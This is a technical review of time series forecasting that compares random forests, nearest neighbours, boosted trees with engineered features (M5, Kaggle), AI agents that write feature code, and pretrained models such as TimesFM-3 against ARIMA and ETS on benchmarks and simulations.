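Forecasting the trend separately made the random forest's forecasts worse on both datasets, and much worse on Tourism. Pritzsche suspects that the decomposition was poor. The trend model may also have contributed, because undamped Holt smoothing can overshoot over a horizon of up to two years. The additive transformation is less likely to overshoot, since it bases the forecast on past rises that followed similar windows.

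With its best preparation, the random forest did about as well as ARIMA with no preparation. But ARIMA also improved with suitable preparation, and its best version was clearly ahead on both datasets. The best preparation for ARIMA differed between the datasets, and a forecaster would have to choose it without seeing the test results. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences in error were.

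### Searching only the same season

Nearest neighbours can match a window from the wrong part of the seasonal cycle. *A specialized lazy learner for time series forecasting* (Martínez, Frías and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasting a cash machine's withdrawals on a Saturday from Friday's value alone. The most similar past value might come from a Tuesday, and the forecast would then be based on the following Wednesday's value. The paper's method searches only training examples whose target falls on the same day of the week as the day being forecast, so Saturday's forecast is an average of past Saturdays.

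They tested this on the NN5 data. The sMAPEs (%) for two choices of $K$ were:

| Lags | $K = 1$, all rows | $K = 1$, same weekday | $K = 7$, all rows | $K = 7$, same weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.04 | 32.87 | 38.98 | 24.18 |
| 1 to 7 | 31.55 | 30.16 | 23.36 | 22.32 |
| 1 to 14 | 32.19 | 31.28 | 22.99 | 22.35 |

The restricted search was better in all 30 tested combinations of lags and $K$. The gain was large with one lag and small with seven or more, because a full week of values already shows which day comes next. However, the restricted search has only a seventh as many rows to choose from. Two years of daily data still leave about 100 Saturdays to search, but a similar restriction by month would leave only ten Decembers in ten years of monthly data.

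*Dealing with seasonality by narrowing the training set in time series forecasting* (Martínez, Frías Bustamante and colleagues, 2018) describes this idea as using a specialised model for each season, and suggests that other learning methods could use it too.

The best score in the 2017 study was 22.12%. In the recurrent-network comparison by Hewamalage and colleagues, ETS scored 21.57% and ARIMA scored 25.91%. Automatic ARIMA seems to handle these series badly, which makes the margin over it less impressive. In Pritzsche's NN5 results, its average rank over 56 days was 152, and forcing it to take a weekly difference improved this to 69. Much of ARIMA's high error could come from the automatic routine leaving out the weekly difference on many series.

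On the NN3 data, Martínez and colleagues report a mean absolute percentage error of 17.06% for nearest neighbours, against 15.64% for ARIMA and 15.52% for ETS. Four neural-network programs did worse, with errors of 18.38% to 20.95%. Nearest neighbours took 4 seconds for the whole set, and ARIMA took 421 seconds. The nearest-neighbour package could not yet handle trends. According to its change log on R-universe, a transformation for trending series was added in 2021, so part of the gap with ARIMA may come from flat forecasts of trending series.

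### Which lags should a forest use?

Each extra lag removes one row of training data. With 100 values, five lags leave 95 rows and 50 lags leave 50. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2017), in *Variable Selection in Time Series Forecasting Using Random Forests*, tested this trade-off between more lags and more training rows on 16,000 simulated series, 1,000 from each of 16 linear processes without trend or seasonality. They fitted forests with 5 to 50 lags, in steps of five, to the first 100 values of each series and forecast the 101st.

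Forests given only a few recent lags generally did best, although the differences were small. Tyralis and Papacharalampous attribute this to the training rows lost with each added lag. Irrelevant lags may also worsen forecasts by giving the trees more chances to split on noise, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Keeping only the lags that a first forest rated as useful helped when there were 20 lags to choose from, but not when there were 50.

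This advice applies to series without seasonality. For seasonal data, Martínez and Frías recommend every lag up to the seasonal period, such as 1 to 12 for monthly series. Pritzsche's results suggest that a shorter list can work if the forest has the month as an input. The thesis compared two full years of lags with just lags 1 and 12. These are the forests' average ranks:

| Inputs | M3 industry | Tourism |
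|---|---|---|
| 24 lags | 98 | 90 |
| Lags 1 and 12 | 93 | 102 |
| 24 lags and month indicators | 97 | 87 |
| Lags 1 and 12 and month indicators | 87 | 86 |

Without month indicators, the shorter list helped on M3 and hurt on the strongly seasonal Tourism series. With them, it did better on both.

### Series that stay within their past range

The limit on extrapolation matters little for a stationary series. If values are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, the chance that the next one exceeds all of the previous 100 is 1 in 101. This helps explain why Papacharalampous and colleagues found machine-learning methods, including random forests, about as useful as classical methods on simulated series and annual river flows. They chose stationary models because they considered them the appropriate default for natural processes. By contrast, single trees and nearest neighbours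 were among the weakest methods in a 2018 comparison on M3's monthly business series.

Even on stationary series, ARIMA keeps an advantage when the data are linear. In the simulations by Tyralis and Papacharalampous, the ARIMA-type model always had the lowest mean absolute error, and for most of the processes it had the correct number of lags and past errors. In one typical case, where each value was 0.6 times the last plus noise, its error was about 5% below that of the best forests. Forests usually beat Theta and the naive rule when the influence of past values faded quickly, and lost to both when it faded slowly.

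The same study forecast the 2016 average temperature at 135 weather stations from the previous 100 years. The naive rule and Theta did best, followed by the better forests, then the ARIMA-type model. That model could not take a full difference, as ordinary automatic ARIMA can, so its forecasts were pulled towards the long-run average. Most of the methods' forecasts were too low, which is unsurprising because 2016 was then the warmest year on record worldwide. Because all 135 forecasts were for that one year, they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank in a more typical one.

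## How much do engineered features add?

A feature is a column in the table a machine-learning model learns from, and feature engineering means choosing and calculating those columns. Besides lags and month indicators, features can include prices, promotions and holidays, which affect sales in ways that past sales alone don't predict. On daily retail data, boosted trees with such features have beaten exponential smoothing by more than a fifth. How much of that gain came from the features is unclear, because the models were also trained on thousands of series together, and some of the forecasts averaged several models.

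### One row for one shop item

Suppose that a shop makes its forecasts on the evening of Sunday 25 May 2025, for each of the next 28 days. The row for a bag of rice on Saturday 14 June might look like this:

| Kind of feature | Column | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Units sold 28 days earlier, on 17 May | 6 |
| Moving average | Mean daily sales from 11 to 17 May | 3.0 |
| Calendar | Day of the week, month | Saturday, June |
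| Holiday | Days until Father's Day | 1 |
| Price | Price divided by its average over the past year | 0.87 |
| Promotion | On promotion that day (1 = yes) | 1 |
| Labels | Product, department, store | Rice 1 kg, dry foods, store 4 |

The target is the number of bags sold on 14 June. The labels let a tree treat departments or stores differently. A model trained on many products can also learn the usual effect of a price cut and apply it to a product whose price has never changed.

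The shortest lag in the row is 28 days because the shop needs a value for every day of the horizon. *Retail Demand Forecasting* (2023) follows the same rule, with moving averages over 7 to 180 days that all end 28 days before the target. *A Comparative Study on Forecasting of Retail Sales* (2022) also uses lag 7. In a 28-day forecast, the lag-7 value is itself a forecast from the eighth day onwards.

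Feature tables grow quickly. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) calculated five statistics over four window lengths for each of four temperature variables, producing 80 columns.

### The M5 competition

The largest public test of such features is M5, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten US stores, or 30,490 series, many with long runs of zeros. Teams also received prices, a calendar of events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits. They forecast 28 days of sales for each product in each store. The organisers summed these forecasts by product, department, category, store and state, and scored the totals as well as the individual forecasts, for 42,840 series on 12 levels.

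The measure was a weighted RMSSE, which scales a forecast's error by that of the plain naive rule. Within each level, a series' weight was proportional to its recent dollar sales, and the 12 levels had equal weight. The single series of total sales therefore had as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series together.

Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the naive rule, 35.8% beat seasonal naive and only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, which was exponential smoothing fitted to each product-store series. The last figure was low partly because teams chose poorly among their own submissions. If every team had picked its best one, 12.2% would have beaten that benchmark. The organisers don't know which methods most teams used, so the 7.5% is not a success rate for machine learning.

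YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with a score of 0.520, which was 22.4% below the benchmark's 0.671. The entry used LightGBM with product and store labels, calendar columns, events, promotions, prices and past sales. Im trained one model per store (10), one per store and category (30) and one per store and department (70), each in a recursive and a non-recursive version, for a total of 220 models. The forecast for each series was the simple average of the six models that covered it. The training loss assumed a Tweedie distribution, which suits sales with many zeros and a few large values. Im chose the final design by comparing the average error and its variability over the last four 28-day periods.

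The winner's lead was much smaller for single products than for totals:

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

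The top 50 teams had the same difficulty, with an average gain of about 3% on the three product levels.

Random variation explains much of this. Suppose that each of 1,000 products sells half a unit more than usual on payday, and that its daily sales also vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. A model that ignores payday has a typical error of $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} = 3.04$ on one product that day. Adding a payday column cuts this to 3.00, a gain of about 1%. When sales of all the products are added together, the random parts mostly cancel and leave an error of $3\sqrt{1000} = 95$, but the missed payday effect adds up to 500. The payday column therefore cuts the typical error in total sales from 509 to 95. A feature that captures a shared effect can thus be valuable for planning deliveries to a whole store even if it barely helps in deciding how many bags of rice to order.

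The winner's ranking also depended on the weights. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the methods on every series and averaged the ranks, Im's entry came 13th among the top 50.

### Features, pooling or averaging?

Averaging models explains little of the lead over exponential smoothing. The fourth-placed entry used one LightGBM model for each store and each week of the horizon, so every forecast came from a single model, and it still beat exponential smoothing by 20.1%. The winner, which averaged models, had 3% lower error, but the two entries also differed in other ways.

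The benchmark evidence on averaging forecasts is mixed. The mean of the ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts for each series scored 0.723, better than ARIMA's 0.908 but worse than exponential smoothing's 0.671. Makridakis and colleagues count this as a success for combining, but it is a success only by average rank, not by the competition's own measure.

Pooling without good features also helped little. The organisers trained perceptrons and random forests with and without pooling, using the last 14 days of sales as inputs and no prices, dates or labels. The pooled versions also had two numbers describing how irregular each product's sales were. Pooling improved the perceptron's score from 0.977 to 0.961 and worsened the forest's from 1.010 to 1.065. All four models did far worse than the best exponential smoothing benchmark. This is a weak test of pooling, because the pooled models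 trained on only three windows from each series.

The clearest evidence on engineered features comes from classical models. The organisers fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to total sales, with and without two extra columns, one counting the states that allowed food-benefit purchases that day and one marking special events. They then divided the forecast among the products according to each product's recent share of sales.

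| Method | All levels | Total sales | Product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.915 |
| With two covariates | 0.679 | 0.350 | 0.917 |
| ARIMA | 0.796 | 0.615 | 0.910 |
| With two covariates | 0.691 | 0.374 | 0.912 |
| Winner | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 |

On total sales, adding two feature columns closed 44% of the gap between exponential smoothing and the winner, and 58% of the gap between ARIMA and the winner. ARIMA can therefore gain a lot from covariates too. These percentages are imprecise because they come from one series over 28 days. The columns made no difference for single products, as expected, because dividing the total by recent shares did not account for which products an event affects.

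Past sales mattered more for single products. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, gave LightGBM calendar and price columns but no past sales, then scaled its forecasts to agree with N-BEATS forecasts of the larger totals. His entry had the best state-level score of the top 50, but its product-level score of 1.023 was slightly worse than that of exponential smoothing. The scaling may have contributed to the weaker product-level result.

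Pooling and features are hard to separate because they depend on each other. One product may have had two price cuts in five years, too few to estimate their effect, while its department has had hundreds. Rerunning the winning models without their price and event columns, and then separately for each product, would show how much features and pooling each contribute.

### Earlier Kaggle contests

Kaggle, the website that hosted M5, had already run several forecasting contests with company data. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six of them. The table gives each winner's error relative to the better of the naive and seasonal naive rules:

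| Contest | Reduction in error | Notable inputs in leading entries |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart departments (2014) | 27% | Holidays lined up from year to year |
| Walmart in stormy weather (2015) | 30% | Weekdays, holidays, days around Black Friday |
| Rossmann stores (2015) | 74% | Promotions, days until and since events, moving averages |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | 27% | Views a quarter, half a year and a year earlier |
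| Corporación Favorita groceries (2018) | 60% | Moving averages by store, item and class |
| Recruit restaurants (2018) | 27% | Reservations already made, moving averages |

In the Rossmann competition, a few simple columns greatly reduced forecast error. A lookup table forecast the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. The winner's error was 31% below the table's and 74% below seasonal naive's, so the table's error must have been about 60% below seasonal naive's. Averaging several boosted-tree models improved on the best single one by about 5%.

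Some of the best features adjusted for holidays. The restaurant data covered only one earlier Golden Week, a cluster of Japanese holidays, so several contestants relabelled holidays as Saturdays, the days before them as Fridays and the days after as Mondays. This generally improved their forecasts a lot. In the 2014 Walmart contest, the third-placed entry aligned the holidays across years and took a weighted average of the two closest weeks from the year before, with adjustments for growth and warm days. It was only 4% worse than the winner, which relied mainly on exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a seasonal pattern learned across stores.

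More covariates did not always help. The 2014 contest also supplied temperature, fuel prices, consumer prices and unemployment, but the top two entries and the fourth ignored them. Bojer and Meldgaard found that promotions, holidays and events were useful in most contests that had them, while weather and economic variables added little. Their evidence is limited to what contestants chose to post. They also used only naive rules as baselines, because missing values meant that ETS and Theta would have needed extra work. The large error reductions therefore don't show by how much the winners would have beaten a carefully prepared ARIMA.

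### Boosted trees against deep networks

Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues (2021) similarly argued in *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that researchers had compared new neural networks with badly prepared boosted trees, which used only covariates from the time step they were predicting. They instead put the most recent values into one row, added the covariates from the latest time step, and trained a separate XGBoost model for each step ahead.

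The error measure is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the observed values. DARNN is a recurrent network with attention, and TRMF is a linear method that describes many series through a few shared patterns.

| Data | ARIMA | DARNN | TRMF | Trees, past values only | Trees, with date and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 0.310 | 0.343 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| Traffic, hourly | 0.594 | 0.132 | 0.161 | 0.568 | 0.112 |
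| Traffic, 5-minute | 0.183 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 0.170 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Date and time columns cut the trees' error by 80% on hourly traffic, by 10% on electricity and by 6% on the five-minute data. They made no difference on exchange rates, which have little seasonality. The traffic figure probably overstates the value of these columns. DARNN reached an error of 0.132 without them, so most of the information was already in the past values, and the trees had not extracted it.

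The trees were compared with some weak baselines. Elsayed and colleagues fitted ARIMA once and apparently forecast the whole test period from that point, 1,488 days for exchange rates, while the trees forecast 24 days at a time from fresh data. Another network, LSTNet, scored 0.997 on electricity and 0.981 on the five-minute traffic data. Forecasting zero throughout would score 1, so these runs must have gone wrong.

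A comparison with published results is more convincing:

| Data | DeepAR | TFT | Trees, with date and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Traffic | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.148 |

Well-designed features made the trees, a simple model, competitive with several deep networks. The trees beat DeepAR on both datasets but clearly lost to TFT, the best network, although the abstract states that they outperformed every network in the study.

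Adding columns for every step of the window, rather than only the latest, barely changed the results. On stock prices, it raised the mean absolute error from 0.063 to 0.078.

### Removing one group at a time

An ablation removes a group of features, retrains the model and measures how much the error changes. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, did this with 118 columns describing daily demand from 2020 to 2023. The typical errors (RMSE) over the last 165 days, in megawatt-hours, were:

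| Inputs | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All 118 | 8,316 | 9,507 |
| Without COVID-19 figures | 8,177 | 9,435 |
| Without past demand | 11,310 | 11,062 |
| Weather and calendar only | 10,641 | 11,339 |

Removing the four lags raised CatBoost's error by 36% and XGBoost's by 16%. Removing the eight columns of COVID-19 cases and deaths lowered both models' errors by 1 or 2%, so those columns seem to have done slight harm. Ghanavati and Mosallaei attribute this to lockdown patterns that no longer applied in late 2022. That is plausible, but changes this small in a single test period could also be chance. In a third model, which combined XGBoost with a neural network, removing the same columns raised the error by 3%.

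An ablation measures only the information that the remaining columns can't replace. Yesterday's demand already reflects the season and much of the weather, so removing the temperature columns might raise the error by less than temperature's real influence on demand would suggest. The ranking of feature groups can also depend on the data. *Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (2026) found that time-of-day terms mattered most in its LightGBM model, but it warns against overinterpreting feature importance on synthetic data.

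### Forecasting from the calendar alone

TabPFN-TS is an extreme test of calendar features because it uses no lags at all. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, describe each time step by three kinds of column:

- its position in the series (1, 2, 3 and so on)
- the year, plus sine and cosine terms for eight calendar cycles, from the second of the minute to the month of the year
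- sine and cosine terms for the strongest cycles that a Fourier transform finds in the series itself, such as tides.

The known values are the targets. The program gives these rows and the columns for future dates to TabPFN-v2, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. The network then fills in all the missing targets at once. Past values still inform the forecast, but as examples to compare dates with rather than as inputs.

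On GIFT-Eval, TabPFN-TS came close behind the leading pretrained forecasters of mid-2025, although its network had never been trained on time series. The features were not enough by themselves, since XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all did worse with the same ones. Forecasts were also much worse with only the position or only the detected cycles than with all three kinds of feature.

Like trees, the method extrapolates poorly. On simulated trends, its forecasts stayed near the range of past values, probably because its training tables seldom required predictions outside that range. Adding a covariate that rose with the trend did not help.

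Hoo and colleagues also report that TabPFN-TS had the best results among several pretrained models on 28 fev-bench tasks with covariates known in advance. But the other models could not use those covariates directly, and the comparison did not include ARIMA with the same inputs. The result shows that the covariates were informative, but not that TabPFN-TS uses them better than a regression would.

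### Values nobody had on the forecast date

A feature leaks the future if its value was not available when the forecast would have been made. In the row for the bag of rice, replacing lag 28 with lag 7 would put sales from 7 June into a forecast made on 25 May. This mistake is easy to make with historical tables because every column is already filled in for every date. Calendar columns are safe, and so are prices and promotions if the shop had set them by the forecast date.

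Testing a model with recorded weather usually understates its error in real use. A grid operator forecasting tomorrow's demand has a weather forecast, while the archive contains the temperature that stations later recorded, sometimes after corrections. A fair test therefore uses the weather forecasts issued at the time. Suppose a model given the true temperature has a typical error of 8,000 megawatt-hours, each degree changes demand by 2,000 megawatt-hours, and temperature forecasts are typically wrong by two degrees. If the two errors are independent, the error in real use is $\sqrt{8000^2 + 4000^2} = 8{,}944$ megawatt-hours, or 12% more than in the test with recorded temperatures.

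The New England study seems to have this problem. Its weather columns are each day's recorded highs, lows and averages, matched by date to that day's demand, and its case counts are matched the same way. The comparison between groups of features then overstates the value of weather data, which a real forecaster would know less precisely. All the models' scores are probably too good as well.

The 2015 Walmart contest openly gave entrants the actual weather and sales from after each storm, yet the winner found that weather columns helped little. Future information therefore doesn't always inflate a score by much, but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

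### AI agents that build the features

Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write the feature code. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had a model repeatedly rewrite forecasting programs and keep the promising versions. The resulting program's forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the official combination of expert forecasts. The test was retrospective and used data as they stood in May 2025, so if hospitals had since corrected their counts, the program had better inputs than the experts had when they made their forecasts.

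In *TimeRSI*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Claude Code on 198 tasks. The agent wrote features and corrections around TimesFM 3.0, a pretrained forecaster whose weights stayed fixed. It tried each change on past data and revised the code based on the errors. The resulting code lowered the scaled error by 1.5% on the TIME benchmark and by about 4.5% on fev-bench, compared with TimesFM 3.0 alone.

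The agent needed feedback to improve the forecasts. When it proposed the same number of programs without learning from their errors, the results were worse than with no agent, by about 1.6% on TIME and 12% on fev-bench. In a parking example, the agent first blended in a separate calendar-based forecast, which increased the error on past data. It then gave the calendar columns to TimesFM directly and added terms for the time of day at weekends, and the final version cut the error by 5.5%. In a supply-chain example, setting the forecast to zero on holidays that had repeatedly had no demand cut the error by 6.7%. Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and both gains are larger than the average.

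Agents that must find their own information have done less well. In *CastWorld*, Pan and Yang (2026) gave such agents 49 core tools and found that most models had limited ability to keep gathering relevant context as they revised a forecast. The models also chose and used forecasting tools poorly, which limited their gains in accuracy. Xu and Tang's (2026) survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, includes ablations in which removing the language model did not reduce forecast accuracy.

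## How do pretrained forecasting models compare with ARIMA?

A pretrained forecasting model is a large network trained once on a huge collection of series, then applied to new series without further training. By late 2026, the best of these models were much more accurate than classical methods on broad benchmarks, where much of the data is hourly or daily. On monthly series, they were roughly as accurate as automatic ARIMA and simple averages of classical forecasts, except when the history was very short.

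### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google Research's *TimesFM-3* presents one of the leading models, a transformer with about 330 million parameters that came out on 31 August 2026. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe how it works, using the developers' blog post, model card and configuration file.

The program first scales the series, most simply by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The first invented shop's 13 monthly values have a mean of 110.2 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so December's sales of 130 become 2.3. If the network's output for January is −0.4, reversing the scaling gives a forecast of 110.2 − 0.4 × 8.5 = 106.8. TimesFM-3 uses a more elaborate version, which also removes a straight line from strongly trending inputs.

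Next, the program cuts the series into patches of 32 values, and the network turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. Ten years of monthly data fill three patches and most of a fourth. The lists then pass through 20 layers. Some layers use attention along time, which updates each patch's list with a mix of the lists from earlier patches, weighted by what the patches contain. Other layers mix information across series, so covariates or related series can affect the forecast.

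The network outputs the whole horizon at once, in blocks of 64 steps, so an 18-month forecast never uses earlier forecasts as inputs. For each step it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the 90th percentile for January is 113, the network forecasts a 10% chance that January sales will exceed 113. The median is the point forecast.

The program fits only the scaling to the new series. All the network's weights come from pretraining on more than a trillion values, including values from public forecasting datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series.

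Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design, with 120 million parameters. It accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts up to 1,024 steps ahead. Some of its synthetic training series come from random autoregressive and exponential-smoothing processes, so it was trained partly on the kinds of data that suit ARIMA and ETS.

### Results on the large benchmarks

The developers of TimesFM-3 report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks, but their charts leave out classical methods. An outside test on fev-bench also placed it near the top. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its own model ranked sixth among 29 methods, behind five pretrained models: TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

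Shchur and colleagues included classical methods in their fev-bench results, which predate TimesFM-3. Their statistical ensemble is the combination of classical methods that came sixth in M4. These are the results on MASE over all 100 tasks:

| Method | Error reduction against seasonal naive (%) | Win rate (%) | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2 | 76.1 | 1.9 |
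| TiRex | 30.0 | 77.0 | 0.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5 | 61.3 | 0.3 |
| CatBoost | 23.7 | 52.4 | 29.5 |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4 | 47.7 | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 20.0 | 0.5 |

Chronos-2's error was 64.5% of seasonal naive's, compared with 83.6% for the ensemble, so its error was 23% lower than the ensemble's. Information beyond each series' own past explains only part of this lead. Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-2's error reduction fell by 4.1 points when it forecast each series from its own past alone, and Chronos-Bolt, an older model that cannot use covariates, still beat the ensemble by 10 points.

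The BOOM leaderboard compares forecasting models on data from the monitoring of computer systems. With the naive rule's MASE set to 1, automatic ARIMA scored 0.824 and ETS 0.842. Two pretrained models had lower errors, Chronos-Bolt at 0.726 and Toto, which was built for this kind of data, at 0.617. Time-MoE, also pretrained, was only slightly better than ARIMA at 0.806, while the pretrained model VisionTS was worse than both ARIMA and ETS at 0.991.

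Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 led their comparison on 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, though its lead over some rivals was not statistically significant. The top of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard changes often. IBM Research has reported first places for two of its models in categories that exclude agents and models with known leakage. *RacineCast-1* later reported first place on the 7 July 2026 leaderboard for a fixed weighted average of four pretrained models. Averaging forecasts therefore still helps, as it did with classical methods.

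A 23% lead over a good classical ensemble is large for this field, since the winning hybrid in M4 beat Comb by less than 10%. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, the practitioner shako (2026) objects that cutting seasonal naive's error by about a third is not a breakthrough, and takes the size of that reduction as a sign that these series contain little more to learn.

The gains also depend on the data. *It's TIME* (2026) found that most models beat seasonal naive by a wider margin on series with strong trends. Performance varied more between models on strongly seasonal series, because the leading models captured the seasonal pattern better than the weaker ones. It varied less on very irregular series.

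### Nine known processes

Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series, which the model cannot have seen in training. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), or 7,200 in all. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw values.

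The table divides TimesFM-3's mean MASE by automatic ARIMA's, so a figure below 1 favours TimesFM-3:

| Process | 24 values | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with one lag | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One past value and one past error | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| The same after differencing, with drift | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, period 12 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
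| ETS with trend and season, period 12 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Sudden jump in level | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Intermittent demand, 70% zeros | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 of the 36 combinations and significantly worse in 9. It had 27 significant wins and 3 losses against the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, which did worse than ARIMA alone because Theta and ETS sometimes failed badly.

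The ARIMA family includes the true model for the first three processes, but this helped ARIMA little, partly because the software has to choose the model's orders (the numbers of lags and past errors) from the data. With 24 values, that choice raised its error by 10 to 14% compared with an ARIMA model given the true orders. The model given the true orders, which are unknown for a real series, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with ARIMA data.

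ARIMA did best on seasonal data with at least four cycles. On the seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length, scoring 1.01 to 1.05 against TimesFM-3's 1.12 to 1.32 (lower is better).

TimesFM-3 was not told that the data were monthly, but this does not seem to explain why it did worse. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave it a sine and cosine pair that identified the month, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal combinations, for example from 1.124 to 1.194 on the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 values. A different way of supplying the month might work better.

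TimesFM-3's lead on intermittent demand is mostly due to the use of MASE as the measure. Its median forecasts were close to zero, and always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE at every length. ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 at all four lengths on RMSSE, which favors forecasts near the mean. Using the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the forecast removed this disadvantage, but it then only matched the average of past demand and Croston's method, a simple technique for intermittent demand.

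### Why classical methods fail with two cycles

With 24 monthly values, both automatic methods almost always chose a model without seasonality, even though they knew the period. ARIMA never chose a seasonal model for either seasonal process. ETS chose one for 8.5% of the seasonal ARIMA series and for none of the series that an ETS process had generated. The mean MASEs were:

| Process, 24 values | Seasonal naive | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA | ETS |
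|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.03 | 1.32 | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| ETS with trend and season | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 3.03 |

On data from its own family, ETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive. The cause was probably the penalty for extra parameters. The software uses a version of the AIC with a correction for short series:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

An ETS model with a trend and 12 seasons has about 17 parameters, including 11 starting values for the seasonal pattern. Simple exponential smoothing has three. With $n = 24$, the penalty terms are 136 for the seasonal model and 7 for the simple one, so the seasonal model would have to cut the squared error on the history by a factor of more than 200 to make up the difference. With $n = 48$, the penalties are 54 and 7, and a factor of 2.7 is enough. The simulated seasonal wave was strong. It rose and fell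 by 10 around its average, with noise of standard deviation 2, but removing it could not cut the squared error 200-fold.

ARIMA has a related problem, since taking one seasonal difference leaves only 12 of the 24 values for fitting the model. Seasonal naive avoids both problems because it uses the known period and estimates no parameters.

These failures occurred in two programs. Ebrahim and El-Kotory had fitted the classical methods in Python with StatsForecast, and the *forecast* package for R failed in the same way, with errors of 3.30 for ETS on the ETS data and 2.87 for ARIMA on the seasonal ARIMA data.

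### A milder worst case, with limits

A forecaster with thousands of series can't check each one, so the risk of a very bad forecast matters as well as the average error. Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided each method's error by that of the best method for the same combination of process and length, so a ratio of 1 means the method was the best.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio, without the two-cycle cases |
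|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method. Theta had its worst result on the seasonal ARIMA process, whose seasonal pattern drifts over time. Theta estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, so its error grew as the series became longer.

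TimesFM-3's advantage held when every series had its own random parameters, with a worst ratio of 1.56 against 2.12 for the best classical method. But the advantage depends on the other methods in the comparison. When the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of receiving the period, the worst ratios were 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA's error in its worst case had not changed, but it was now closer to the best method's error because seasonal naive no longer had the known period that had made it so accurate with two cycles.

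Other pretrained models were less robust. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. All but TimesFM-2.5 did worse than ARIMA, whose worst ratio was 2.22.

TimesFM-3 also lost its worst-case advantage over ARIMA when Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated the simulation with 48 steps to forecast. With the process that levels off excluded, TimesFM-3's error over steps 25 to 48 was at worst 1.80 times the best method's, against 1.41 times for ARIMA. In the median case, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method.

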